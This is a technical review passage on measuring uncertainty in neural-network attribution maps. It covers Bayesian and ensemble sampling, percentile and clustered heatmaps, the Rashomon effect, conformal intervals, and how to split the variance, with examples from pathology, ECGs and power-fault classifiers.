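Bykov and colleagues prove this equation for any method that is linear in the function it explains and that applies the same rule whatever the weights are. A method is linear if its explanation of a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their explanations. The gradient qualifies because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Multiplying the gradient by the input preserves linearity, and so does averaging it along a path, so integrated gradients also qualifies as long as every draw of the weights uses the same reference. The basic LRP rule qualifies on ReLU networks because it reduces to gradient times input. The equation can fail only at inputs that lie exactly on a kink in some network's output, and these have probability zero.

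The result saves a lot of memory. Explaining the mean output directly would require holding all 100 networks and their intermediate values in memory at once. With the theorem, a computer can explain one network at a time, add each heatmap to a running total, and discard the network.

Shapley values also meet the condition if "absent" means the same thing for every draw. Occlusion, which replaces part of the input with a neutral value and records how much the output falls, meets it too. Taking absolute values breaks the condition. If two networks have gradients of 2 and −2, the mean of their absolute gradients is 2, but their mean output has a gradient of 0. Most of the experiments use the epsilon rule or LRP-CMP, a composite that uses different LRP rules in different layers, and the theorem covers neither. The epsilon rule is almost the same as the basic rule when ε is as small as the 10⁻⁹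 used in the 2020 experiments, but LRP-CMP differs from the basic rule by design.

It is also unclear which mean output the theorem refers to. A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging probabilities, but heatmaps usually explain logits. Suppose two networks give a patch logit gaps of 0 and 6. The mean gap is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953, but the mean of the two probabilities is 0.749. An average of the logit explanations therefore accounts for the 0.953, not the 0.749 that the doctor sees.

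### Maps that describe no network

A summary computed separately for each feature loses information about which attributions occur together in the same network, as the networks 3x₁ and 3x₂ from the previous section show. Suppose half of the draws compute the first function and half the second, for a patch with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Their mean attribution, (1.5, 1.5), correctly explains the averaged model but neither network. The percentile maps, (0, 0) for the Intersection and (3, 3) for the Union, are further from the individual networks' attributions. They add up to logit gaps of 0 and 6, while every network in the set has a gap of 3. Percentile maps therefore do not satisfy completeness, even when every heatmap used to compute them does.

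The loss is clearer in a second set of networks, where half of the draws compute 3x₁ + 3x₂ and the other half have learned nothing and always return 0.

| | Half 3x₁, half 3x₂ | Half 3x₁ + 3x₂, half 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions in the two halves | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) |
| Mean | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Intersection | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Union | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| UAI+ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
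| Probabilities of cancer | 0.953 and 0.953 | 0.998 and 0.5 |

All four maps are identical for the two sets. In the first set, every network predicts cancer with fairly high confidence, but the networks base that prediction on different features. In the second, half of the networks detect strong evidence of cancer and half detect none. The sets differ in whether the scores for crowding and staining rise together or one rises as the other falls. The covariance in the variance identity measures this relationship, and no map built one feature at a time contains it.

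The trade-off occurs in trained networks too. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, studied a classifier for faults in electrical supply. They drew three sets of weights from one Laplace posterior and gave the three resulting networks a voltage signal containing both a flicker (a repeated fluctuation) and a sag (a temporary drop). All three labelled the signal correctly, with similar accuracy and predictive entropy, but their explanations differed in whether they attributed the label to the sag, the flicker or both.

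Sarpong and Commey list as an open problem whether an attribution should be a distribution over whole vectors of scores and, if so, what the separate distribution for each feature should mean. The table suggests, as a partial answer, that the separate distributions are enough to measure how far the draws agree about one pixel, but that a doctor cannot tell from them whether two highlighted regions are joint evidence or alternatives.

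### Grouping the explanations

Clustering works on whole heatmaps, so it can recover what the percentile maps lose. Bykov and colleagues use Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, a technique that other researchers designed for comparing the explanations of many different inputs. Here it compares many explanations of a single input:

1. Rescale each of the N heatmaps and shrink it by averaging neighbouring pixels, so that small shifts matter less.
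2. Link each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, the k heatmaps most similar to it.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links, the graph Laplacian. The number of eigenvalues at or near zero, before the first large jump, suggests how many groups there are.
4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to assign each heatmap to a group, and average the heatmaps in each group.

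The strength of a pattern is the share of heatmaps in its group. For the draws split between 3x₁ and 3x₂, the procedure would return two groups of equal strength with averages proportional to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which describes the draws accurately. However, because of the rescaling, networks that compute x₁ and 5x₁ would be in the same group.

The published example uses an image of trousers from Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A dropout network's explanations of this one image fell into seven clusters, whose average heatmaps emphasise different parts of it.

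The interpretation of the seven clusters differs between the two versions of the paper. In the 2021 preprint, Bykov and colleagues claimed that Bayesian neural networks implicitly use "multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies". They attributed these strategies to the modes of the posterior, which are separate peaks in the distribution over weights, and treated each mode as roughly one strategy. In the journal version, they describe the method without assuming that clusters correspond to distinct posterior modes, and they call the clustering exploratory. But the stronger claim remains in that version's introduction and in the caption to the trousers figure.

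The later caution is right, and the study of electrical faults is good evidence for it. Chen and colleagues drew 500 explanations of one signal from a Laplace posterior and sorted them into five clusters with k-means. A Laplace posterior is a single Gaussian with one mode, so the five clusters cannot correspond to five modes. They also report that the emphasis moved gradually away from the true disturbance from one cluster to the next, which sounds more like a continuous range cut into five pieces than five strategies. K-means always returns as many groups as the user requests, so finding clusters is weak evidence that the draws fall into separate types.

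### How many draws are enough

This method requires N attributions per input, plus time to sort the scores. With dropout and LRP, it takes about 100 forward and backward passes instead of one. Occlusion takes more computation. Chen and colleagues need 74 forward passes to explain one signal once and 7,400 to explain it for 100 draws. A 100-network ensemble also requires 100 training runs.

Bykov and colleagues found 100 draws sufficient for a coarse assessment but warned that estimating the 1st percentile or lower would require more. Order statistics support this. The fifth-smallest of 100 draws estimates the 5th percentile, but it can easily fall anywhere between the true 2nd and 10th percentiles. The smallest draw roughly estimates the 1st percentile, and a single unusual draw can determine its value.

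In their study of electrical faults, Chen and co-authors give the percentiles a coverage guarantee. If the draws are exchangeable (their order carries no information), the score from a further draw falls between the k-th and l-th smallest of N scores with probability (l − k)/(N + 1). For the 5th and 95th of 100 scores, this is 90/101, or about 0.89. The guarantee applies to one feature at a time, so if ten features varied independently, a new heatmap would stay inside all ten intervals only about 32 per cent of the time.

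More draws remove only part of the error. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, prove a bound on the error in the mean heatmap that keeps two sources apart. For d features with scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature satisfies

error in the mean ≤ W + √( ln(2d/δ) / 2N )

W is the distance between the explanation distribution under the exact posterior and the one under the approximation in use. The second term is sampling error. For a signal with 640 features and δ = 0.05, it is 0.23 with 100 draws and 0.023 with 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and the usual error is smaller. W does not depend on the number of draws N. Estimating W requires a trustworthy reference for the exact posterior's explanations, which nobody has for a large network.

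### Scores on digits and lung tissue

The main experiment in the journal version uses handwritten digits pasted on random photographic backgrounds. The background carries no information about the label, so an accurate network has to rely on the digit. Bykov and colleagues used dropout, the Laplace approximation, and an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks to sample weights for the same small architecture. They made 100 heatmaps with the epsilon rule for each of 10,000 test images.

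Each map gets two scores. The localisation score (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is chance level. Relevance mass is the share of the positive attribution that lies on the digit, and a random map gets 0.25. The baseline is the ordinary heatmap of a single network with the mean weights. The ensemble has no such network, so it has no baseline.

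| Map | Ensemble: AUC / mass | Laplace: AUC / mass | Dropout: AUC / mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| Baseline | none | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.94 |

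Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Union covers the object well and that whatever the Intersection marks as positive is very likely to lie on the object. Both conclusions fit the numbers, but the AUC figures have a less favourable explanation. The Intersection's AUC of 0.16 is far below chance and means that a background pixel outranks a digit pixel 84 per cent of the time. This would happen if scores on the digit varied widely in both directions while scores on the background stayed near zero. The 5th percentile of the digit scores would then be very negative, placing the digit below the background in the Intersection, and the 95th percentile would be very positive, placing it above the background in the Union.

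If every pixel's scores were symmetric around zero, the two AUCs would add up to 1, and the actual sums are close to that, at 1.04, 1.01 and 1.03. The Union's high AUC on the digits may therefore mostly reflect larger and more variable attributions there. The absolute value of one ordinary heatmap might have nearly as high an AUC, but the published table doesn't include it.

For Laplace, the Intersection has a lower relevance mass than the baseline (0.78 against 0.85), which contradicts the journal text's further claim that the Intersection's is by far the best. The Intersection's standard deviation is 0.41, almost the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1 with this mean, so nearly every image must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. One likely reason is that no pixel stayed positive at the 5th percentile for about a fifth of the images, and the scoring counted an empty map as 0.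 If so, the Intersection was very precise on the remaining images.

The medical experiment uses 22,302 patches from 200 cases of non-small-cell lung cancer at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A VGG16 network with dropout, trained to separate cancer from non-cancer, classified 86.96 per cent of the test patches correctly. About 70 per cent of the training patches were non-cancerous. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells with points on some of the images, and Bykov and colleagues measured how well each map ranked the marked places above the rest.

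| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.653 |
| Mean | 0.664 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

The AUC rises at every step. The gain from the baseline to the 99th percentile is 0.067, and the step from the baseline to the median accounts for over two fifths of it. The standard deviation of each AUC across images is about 0.17, so the AUC varies much more between images than between maps. The small gain could still be consistent across images, because all the maps were evaluated on the same ones. But the paper reports neither the spread of the per-image differences nor a significance test, so it is unclear how reliable the gain is.

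Bykov and colleagues recommend high percentiles for screening, where the main danger is missing a small tumour, and the table gives this some support. They recommend low percentiles for finding the regions most likely to be cancer, but the table does not support this, since the 1st and 5th percentiles do worse than the ordinary heatmap. AUC may be the wrong test here, because it measures the ranking of the whole image and the recommendation concerns only the few highest-ranked regions. Counting how many of those regions contain marked cells would show whether the recommendation holds. Bykov and colleagues also predict faster diagnosis, but they report no trial in which pathologists used the maps.

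### Matching the object or matching the network

Localisation scores measure how well a heatmap matches the object's location, but an explanation is supposed to show what the network used, which may not be the object. If a network relied on a watermark next to a horse, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the watermark would score worse than a misleading one that highlighted the horse. Random backgrounds reduce this problem for digits but don't remove it. The empty middle of a 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8, so if a network used the absence of a stroke there, a correct heatmap would assign relevance to pixels that aren't part of the digit.

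Pixel flipping tests a heatmap by replacing its highest-scoring pixels with random values, a few at a time, and recording how fast the network's score for the true class falls. A steeper fall means that the heatmap highlighted pixels on which the output depended. In 2020 Bykov and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 digits and 300 photographs with dropout networks. The 5th and 25th percentile maps beat ordinary LRP for roughly the first 12 per cent of the pixels, but after that they were worse at finding moderately relevant pixels. This is the best evidence that low percentiles work as intended, because it concerns the highest-ranked pixels and does not assume that the network relied on the right object. However, images full of random pixels resemble nothing in the training data, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

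Perturbation measures can be applied to a distribution of explanations more easily than the journal version suggests. It leaves the test out on the grounds that these measures suit networks with a single explanation. But each percentile map gives a single ranking of the pixels, and the 2020 experiment had already used the maps as rankings. Chen and colleagues also include deletion and insertion scores, which follow the same principle, in their evaluation of electrical fault signals.

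The undisturbed voltage in those signals is a known sine wave, so subtracting it from a simulated signal shows exactly where the disturbance is. Low percentile maps from a Laplace posterior located voltage sags and oscillatory transients significantly better than the ordinary heatmap, but results for many other disturbances varied by type. In their more general study, Chen and colleagues also found that the mean occlusion map of a deep ensemble improved localisation for some types of disturbance and not for others. The best percentile thus appears to depend on the feature the network is meant to detect, and a user without marked examples has no obvious way to choose it.

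### Dependence on the approximate posterior

Every figure above depends on the method used to sample the weights. On the digits, with the same architecture and training task, the Intersection's relevance mass was 1.00 for the ensemble, 0.99 for dropout and 0.78 for Laplace. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions hold only relative to the approximation they chose.

With dropout, the experimenter sets part of the spread directly. Take a network that computes 3x₁ through a single unit, and switch that unit off with probability p. Dropout scales up the surviving units to keep the average unchanged, so for x₁ = 1 the attribution is 3/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is

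Var(R₁) = 9p / (1 − p)

The standard deviation is 1 at p = 0.1 and 3 at p = 0.5, even though the trained weights are the same. The formula doesn't include the number of training slides, so if the network were retrained on ten times as many slides and ended up with the same weights, the measured explanation uncertainty would be the same, although the epistemic part should have shrunk. The digit experiment used rates of 0.25 and 0.5 in different layers.

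The Laplace method sets the width of its weight distribution from the curvature of the fit to the training data, but in practice users adjust that width too. Chen and colleagues multiply the curvature by a factor chosen to make the sampled networks' confidence match their confidence on validation data. They also check that the sampled networks still classify well. Their 100 networks had a mean accuracy of 98.16 per cent, compared with 98.20 for the original. Without such a check, a wide spread of explanations might come from weights changed so much that the networks no longer do the task.

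A Gaussian around the trained weights can also come from a method that isn't Bayesian. NoiseGrad, an earlier method by Bykov and others, multiplies the weights by random noise to get smoother heatmaps. The 2021 preprint notes that NoiseGrad's explanations are to some extent similar to those from a Laplace posterior. The journal version instead stresses that NoiseGrad's noise has no connection to a posterior. That is true of how the noise arises, but it does not explain why the results look alike.

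Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested whether common approximations behave as Bayes' rule requires. They examined the Laplace method; variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior during training; SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through near its end; and SGLD, which adds noise to the training steps. On artificial regression problems and real image classification, all four updated inconsistently and forgot old data when new data arrived in sequence. A positive pixel in the Intersection means that 95 per cent of the draws agree on its sign, but reading this as a 95 per cent probability that the right network uses the pixel would require a posterior that these methods do not reliably produce.

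## Measuring explanation uncertainty by training the network again

Another way to obtain members is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. The spread of the explanations then depends on the training data, the architecture, the optimiser, any penalty on large weights and when training stops. This method needs no approximate posterior, so the width of a Gaussian or a dropout rate at test time does not affect the spread.

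### Why equally accurate networks can have different reasons

Correlated features can stand in for one another, and this lets networks agree on an answer while basing it on different parts of the input. Suppose crowding (x₁) and dark staining (x₂) each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over n training patches, with a correlation of ρ. The score to predict is x₁ plus random noise with a variance of 1. If least squares fits the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then

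Var(w₁) = 1 / (n(1 − ρ²)) and Var(w₁ + w₂) = 2 / (n(1 + ρ))

With 100 patches and a correlation of 0.99, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.10. For a patch with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gradient times input attributions equal the weights, and the prediction equals their sum. The prediction's standard deviation is therefore about one seventh of either attribution's. Using a hundred times as many patches would divide both standard deviations by ten, leaving their ratio unchanged. If the correlation were exactly 1, no number of patches would separate the effects of the two features.

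In this linear model, the weights change only when the patches change, because least squares has a single solution for a given set of patches and training reaches it from any starting point. A neural network usually has many solutions that fit about equally well, so a new random start alone can change the explanations for its predictions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. One of their examples predicts pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that geneticists usually sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors with different choices of variant. All of them performed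 about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

Bad reasons can also have sources other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink carried information missing from the rest of the image, so any network that made the best possible predictions on those images would have to use it. As with the metal tokens in x-rays, training the network again would not reveal this shortcut.

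Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, had already named the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, defines it as the existence of many different but equally good models. Later researchers made this precise with the Rashomon set, which contains every model f in some class whose loss L is within a tolerance ε of the best:

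L(f) ≤ L_best + ε

A Rashomon set can include models that no training run would reach. Repeated training samples only the models that the training procedure tends to produce, so it can miss explanations from other models that perform equally well.

### How far the attributions of retrained models differ

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested which random part of training matters most. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only the dropout pattern, or all three. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of up to three percentage points of the best. For pairs of these networks that predicted the same class for an input, they measured the share of top-ranked features the two had in common.

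On three tabular datasets, different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and varying everything at once gave similar results. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. An ensemble whose members share their starting weights and differ only in data order would tend to understate explanation uncertainty. On two image datasets, the three sources differed less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10 per cent of a small colour image contains about 307 values. But two random selections of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are.

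Networks that predict the same class can still give different outputs. If their attributions are complete, networks with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 must have different attributions, so part of the disagreement could come from different confidence. An earlier experiment by Müller and others avoided this problem. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025), Müller's team trained models from different starts to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset and still found significant disagreement between their explanations.

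Spieker and colleagues studied models that predict a car's actions, such as steering left while driving slowly, from the positions and movements of the objects around it. They trained 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene as a network of related objects, and kept the 32 that came within 5 per cent of the best performance. They also trained 100 sets of boosted decision trees, all of which met the same threshold. For each scene, they ranked about 40 features by SHAP score and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement.

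The trees had a mean W of 0.32 and the neural networks 0.07. With 32 networks, a W of 0.07 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.04 between pairs, so one network's ranking is almost no help in predicting another's. Counting only correct predictions raised the figures to 0.40 and 0.14. That rise may be an artefact, because random rankings from m models have an average W of 1/m, and leaving out the models that were wrong about a scene makes m smaller.

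Spieker and colleagues are reassured that the models agree better on the few most influential features, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. But their version of kappa sets chance agreement at one half, which assumes that a random model would call half the features important. Models that each picked one of 45 features at random would score 0.91, and models that picked five at random would score 0.60. The kappa values are therefore poor evidence of agreement, and the low W is more informative.

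### An ensemble for clinical time series

Wickstrøm and colleagues used retraining to mark which parts of a patient's record an explanation can safely point to. Each of their ensembles has ten convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a time series. The last convolutional layer has 128 filters and keeps the series at its original length, so every filter has a value at every time step. Class activation mapping turns these values into a score for each time step t:

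r_t = Σₖ wₖ zₖ,ₜ

Here zₖ,ₜ is the value of filter k at time t, and wₖ is the weight that connects the filter to the class. The average of r_t over the series equals the class's logit, apart from any constant term, so the raw scores are complete up to a scale factor.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then set negative scores to zero and rescale each network's scores to run from 0 to 1:

r̃_t = (r_t − min r) / (max r − min r)

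This makes scores comparable across networks, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness. Like the heatmap rescaling discussed earlier, it also removes differences in the strength of the evidence. The ensemble's spread therefore measures disagreement about where the evidence is, but not about how strong it is.

The ensemble's explanation at each time step is the mean μ_t of the ten rescaled scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation σ_t. A filter then removes the uncertain parts by setting μ_t to zero wherever σ_t is at or above its average over that patient's series.

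Because the threshold is relative, the filter removes time steps even when the networks nearly agree on all of them. If the deviations are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, the average is 0.02, so the filter removes the third time step. If they are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.45, the average is 0.35, so the filter keeps the first two, although the networks disagree badly on them. A time step that the filter keeps is more certain than the average for that patient but may still be uncertain, so a doctor would need to see the deviations as well as the filtered map.

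#### Spikes, heartbeats and infections

To test the method where the right answer is known, Wickstrøm and colleagues generated noisy waves of 250 time steps, each with a spike pointing up or down. The network had to tell the two apart. The spike lasts five steps, and with two steps on either side this makes nine relevant steps. They define two measures, both based on the k highest-scoring steps:

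- Relevance accuracy is the share of the known relevant steps that appear among the top k.
- Relevance consistency is the share of the top k steps that two separately trained models have in common, averaged over pairs of models.

At k = 9, the relevance accuracy was 0.703 for single networks and 0.736 for ensembles. (The published table has 1.703 for single networks, which must be a misprint, since the measure cannot exceed 1.) At k = 15, the figures were 0.935 and 0.950. Random scores would give 0.036 at k = 9, so single networks found most of the spike and ensembles did slightly better.

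The gains in consistency were larger. The second task was to determine whether a recording of a single heartbeat, 96 time steps long, came from a patient having a heart attack. It had only 100 training examples.

| Top k | Spikes: single | Spikes: ensemble | Heartbeats: single | Heartbeats: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
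| 15 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Averaging ten maps makes the result more stable whatever the maps contain, so the ensemble's higher consistency is not in itself a reason to trust it more, although Wickstrøm and colleagues treat it as one. If half of all trained networks relied on one part of the heartbeat and half on another, every large ensemble would highlight both parts about equally, and the ensembles would agree with each other even though their members did not. The columns for single networks are therefore the better guide to explanation uncertainty. In those columns, two networks trained on the same heartbeats shared fewer than three of their top five time steps on average.

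The ensemble did not classify heartbeats much better either. Its recall, the share of heart attacks it detected, was 0.755, compared with 0.741 for single networks, and its precision was slightly lower. For one correctly classified heart attack, the mean map highlighted three regions, but the filter left only a steep early rise in the ST period, a part of the trace where rapid changes are associated with heart attacks.

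The third task was to detect infections after surgery from daily measurements of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood. The data came from 883 patients at the University Hospital of North Norway, 232 of whom had an infection. The ensemble's precision was 0.978, compared with 0.947 for single networks, and its recall was 0.936, compared with 0.922. The protein normally rises after an operation and then falls, and a second rise suggests infection. For one infected patient, the mean map marked several periods as relevant, but the filter kept only a rise around day 13.

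Both surviving regions make medical sense, but they come from two chosen examples. The paper does not report whether filtering improves relevance accuracy on the spike data, where this could have been tested. The infection map is also less precise in time than it looks. The filters in the three layers span 7, 5 and 3 steps, so the score at one step can depend on measurements from 13 of the 20 days in the series.

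### Explanations as estimates from finite data

Training ten networks on the same patients shows how much the explanations depend on the random start, but not how different they might have been with other patients. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) address that question in *But Are You Sure?* by treating a trained network's attribution as a statistical estimate. It estimates the explanation of the best possible model, the one that would predict best on unlimited data. Like any estimate from a finite sample, it should come with an interval.

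Their test case shows why the spread across refitted models is not a reliable interval for feature importance. They used three features, two of them with a correlation of 0.99, and drew 100 different true linear models with 100 training examples each. The intervals from every method were meant to contain the true feature importance 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | How often the interval contained the truth | Average width |
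|---|---|---|
| Refitting on subsamples of the data | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 0.96 | 1.05 |

Refitting gave by far the narrowest intervals, and they missed the true explanation about half the time. A likely reason is that Marx and colleagues fitted the models with ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) on the two correlated features predict almost equally well, but their sums of squares are 1 and 0.5, so the penalty favours splitting the weight. All the refitted models then split it, so their explanations are similar but wrong.

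The frequentist method considers every model whose training loss is within a certain distance of the lowest, so it does not depend on which models the training recipe favours. These models form a Rashomon set whose tolerance comes from statistical theory, and the method reports the smallest and largest attribution in the set. To find these extremes, it trains models to fit the data while pushing one attribution as low or as high as possible. The intervals are very wide because the theory has to cover the worst case. The Bayesian method takes percentiles of explanations drawn from the posterior, but its guarantee requires exact draws, which are infeasible for a large network.

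#### How the conformal intervals work

The conformal method replaces the posterior with simulation. It requires a prior, a distribution from which to draw plausible true models, and then takes five steps:

1. Train a network on the real data and explain it.
2. Draw a model from the prior, treat it as the truth, and use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a network on these labels with the same recipe, explain both the drawn model and the trained one, and record the distance between the two explanations.
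4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T drawn models, usually 100.
5. Sort the distances and choose one near the top as the margin τ. For 95 per cent coverage with T = 100, this is the 96th smallest.

The interval for an attribution is then the real network's score plus or minus τ. If the real truth also came from the prior, its distance from the real network's explanation is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 simulated distances. The chance that it is no larger than the 96th smallest of them is 96/101, or just over 95 per cent.

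This 95 per cent coverage is an average over all the truths that the prior could produce and all the data they could generate, not a probability for the dataset at hand. When the method uses a plain distance, the real labels have no effect on τ, because step 2 replaces them. They determine only the centre of the interval, so its width is the same for a confusing set of labels as for a clear one.

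The guarantee also assumes that the prior is right. Marx and colleagues tried two wrong priors on the linear problem. When the true weights were centred on 1 instead of 0, coverage fell to 0.75 for the Bayesian intervals and rose to 0.99 for the conformal intervals. When the true weights had half the assumed variance, coverage stayed above 0.95 for both methods. Marx and colleagues did not test a prior that was too narrow, which is the error most likely to make the intervals too short.

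#### The digit "2" with more training data

Marx and colleagues applied the conformal method to networks trained on different numbers of handwritten digits. They gave each network the same image of a "2" and used a version of SHAP for neural networks to score each pixel's effect on the probability of "2". A pixel's uncertainty is the difference between its highest and lowest plausible scores. This uncertainty fell as the training set grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 examples, and was negligible by 10,000. The paper presents the results as maps without numerical values, so the size of each drop is unclear.

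Marx and colleagues suggest that digit networks may converge on the same explanations once they have enough data, but they add that the result may depend on the prior, and that a meaningful prior for the weights of a convolutional network is difficult to choose. The result also may not hold for harder images. Apicella and colleagues trained on more than 40,000 pictures per dataset and still found noticeable differences between the attributions of equally accurate networks. On tabular data, the outcome varied by dataset. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important for predicting a car's fuel consumption, but the intervals for a protein dataset did not allow a meaningful ranking of the features.

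#### Retraining on different parts of the data

In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues varied both the random start and the training examples. They trained boosted trees and small neural networks on random subsets of three tabular datasets and computed the variance of each feature's score across the models. They compared ordinary test cases with cases where the models' predicted probabilities differed unusually widely.

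For predicting income from census data, the average variance of exact Shapley values was 0.07 thousandths for ordinary cases and 0.39 thousandths for uncertain ones. With integrated gradients, the figures were 20.0 and 46.5 thousandths. Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in the prediction spreads to the explanation. For complete attributions, some of this is unavoidable because, by the variance identity, the scores must vary when the outputs do. With SmoothGrad, here integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, the variance on the census data was no higher for uncertain cases (20.0 thousandths) than for ordinary ones (20.4 thousandths), although it was higher on the other two datasets.

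Subset size affected the measured variance more than the number of models did, and adding models beyond about 60 changed little. Anyone who reports this variance should therefore also report how much of the data each model was trained on.

### When only one network is deployed

A hospital that installs one network might object that only that network's explanations matter. The network has one set of weights, so an exact explanation method gives one set of attributions for each patch. If the network uses crowded nuclei, then on this view it is irrelevant that a network trained from a different starting point would have used dark staining.

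This objection is correct when the goal is to check the installed network. Marx and colleagues distinguish between auditing a model, to learn what the model depends on, and scientific inquiry, to learn what the outcome depends on in the world. An auditor who wants to know whether the installed network uses a scratch on the glass should examine that network. How much attributions vary across retrained networks does not determine whether the installed network's attributions are right.

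The spread measures how far the data and the training recipe determine a network's reasons for its prediction. This matters to a doctor who uses the heatmap to locate a tumour. If half of the equally accurate networks highlight another region, the training slides do not support her conclusion about the tissue, even if the heatmap faithfully describes the installed network. The spread also matters when the hospital retrains the network on new slides, because the highlighted region may move even if the diagnosis stays the same.

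The spread also matters to people choosing between models. Shaikhina and colleagues describe a case, based on a real one, of a data scientist at an insurer who had several equally accurate models for predicting claims. Some relied on past driving records in a way that looked odd to her and a colleague, so she discarded them and deployed a model that did not use those records. It rated a higher proportion of new customers as low risk, and she suspected that it was missing some who were likely to claim. The true outcomes would not be known for months, so she could not check, and she withdrew the model for fear of the damage it might do. The disagreement between the models was a sign that the data supported more than one explanation, but she used it to pick the one she already found plausible.

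The objection does not apply if the hospital installs the whole ensemble, because the other networks are part of the deployed model. Shaikhina and colleagues found that the Shapley values of an ensemble matched the average of its members' values to five decimal places. The average is therefore the correct explanation of the deployed model's output, and the spread shows how much the explanations differ between its members.

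## Separating the model's uncertainty from the explanation method's error

A network with fixed weights computes one function. If that function is 3x₁, crowding produced the whole score for the tissue patch, and nothing inside the network is in doubt. The uncertainty belongs to the people who want to know something about the network or the tissue. Papers use the name "explanation uncertainty" for three different gaps in their knowledge:

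- The training data may not determine the reasons, as with the networks 3x₁ and 3x₂.
- The explanation method may only estimate its scores, as LIME does from randomly altered copies of the patch.
- Explanation methods, and even two settings of one method, can define "contribution" differently. Someone who compares two heatmaps may be looking at correct answers to different questions.

Neither more training slides nor more copies of the patch will help someone who has not decided what to measure.

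### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates undetermined reasons from estimation error. Let R be the score that a method gives to one feature, and let W be the weights of a network drawn from the posterior or an ensemble. Then

Var(R) = Var_W( E[R | W] ) + E_W( Var(R | W) )

E[R | W] is the average score over infinitely many runs of the explanation method on one network. Its variance across networks measures how much uncertainty about the reasons for a prediction remains given the data. Var(R | W) is the variance between runs on one network, and its average across networks is the sampling variance. Chen and colleagues include this split of the total variance in their general framework.

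If half of the networks compute 3x₁ and half compute 3x₂, the score for crowding again has a variance of 2.25 between networks. If repeated runs on any one network have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sampling variance is 0.25 and the total is 2.5. Using ten times as many copies of the patch cuts the sampling variance to 0.025. The variance between networks is still 2.25, so the total falls only to 2.275.

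Running the explanation method once per network gives only the total variance. Chen and colleagues run LIME once on each sampled network and acknowledge that this cannot separate the model's uncertainty from the method's error. Two runs per network are enough to separate them. The differences between runs on the same network give an estimate of 0.25 for the method's variance. The variance of the two-run averages is 2.25 + 0.25/2 = 2.375, and subtracting half of 0.25 leaves 2.25 for the variance between networks. Gradient times input and LRP involve no random sampling, so all the variance in their explanations comes from differences between networks.

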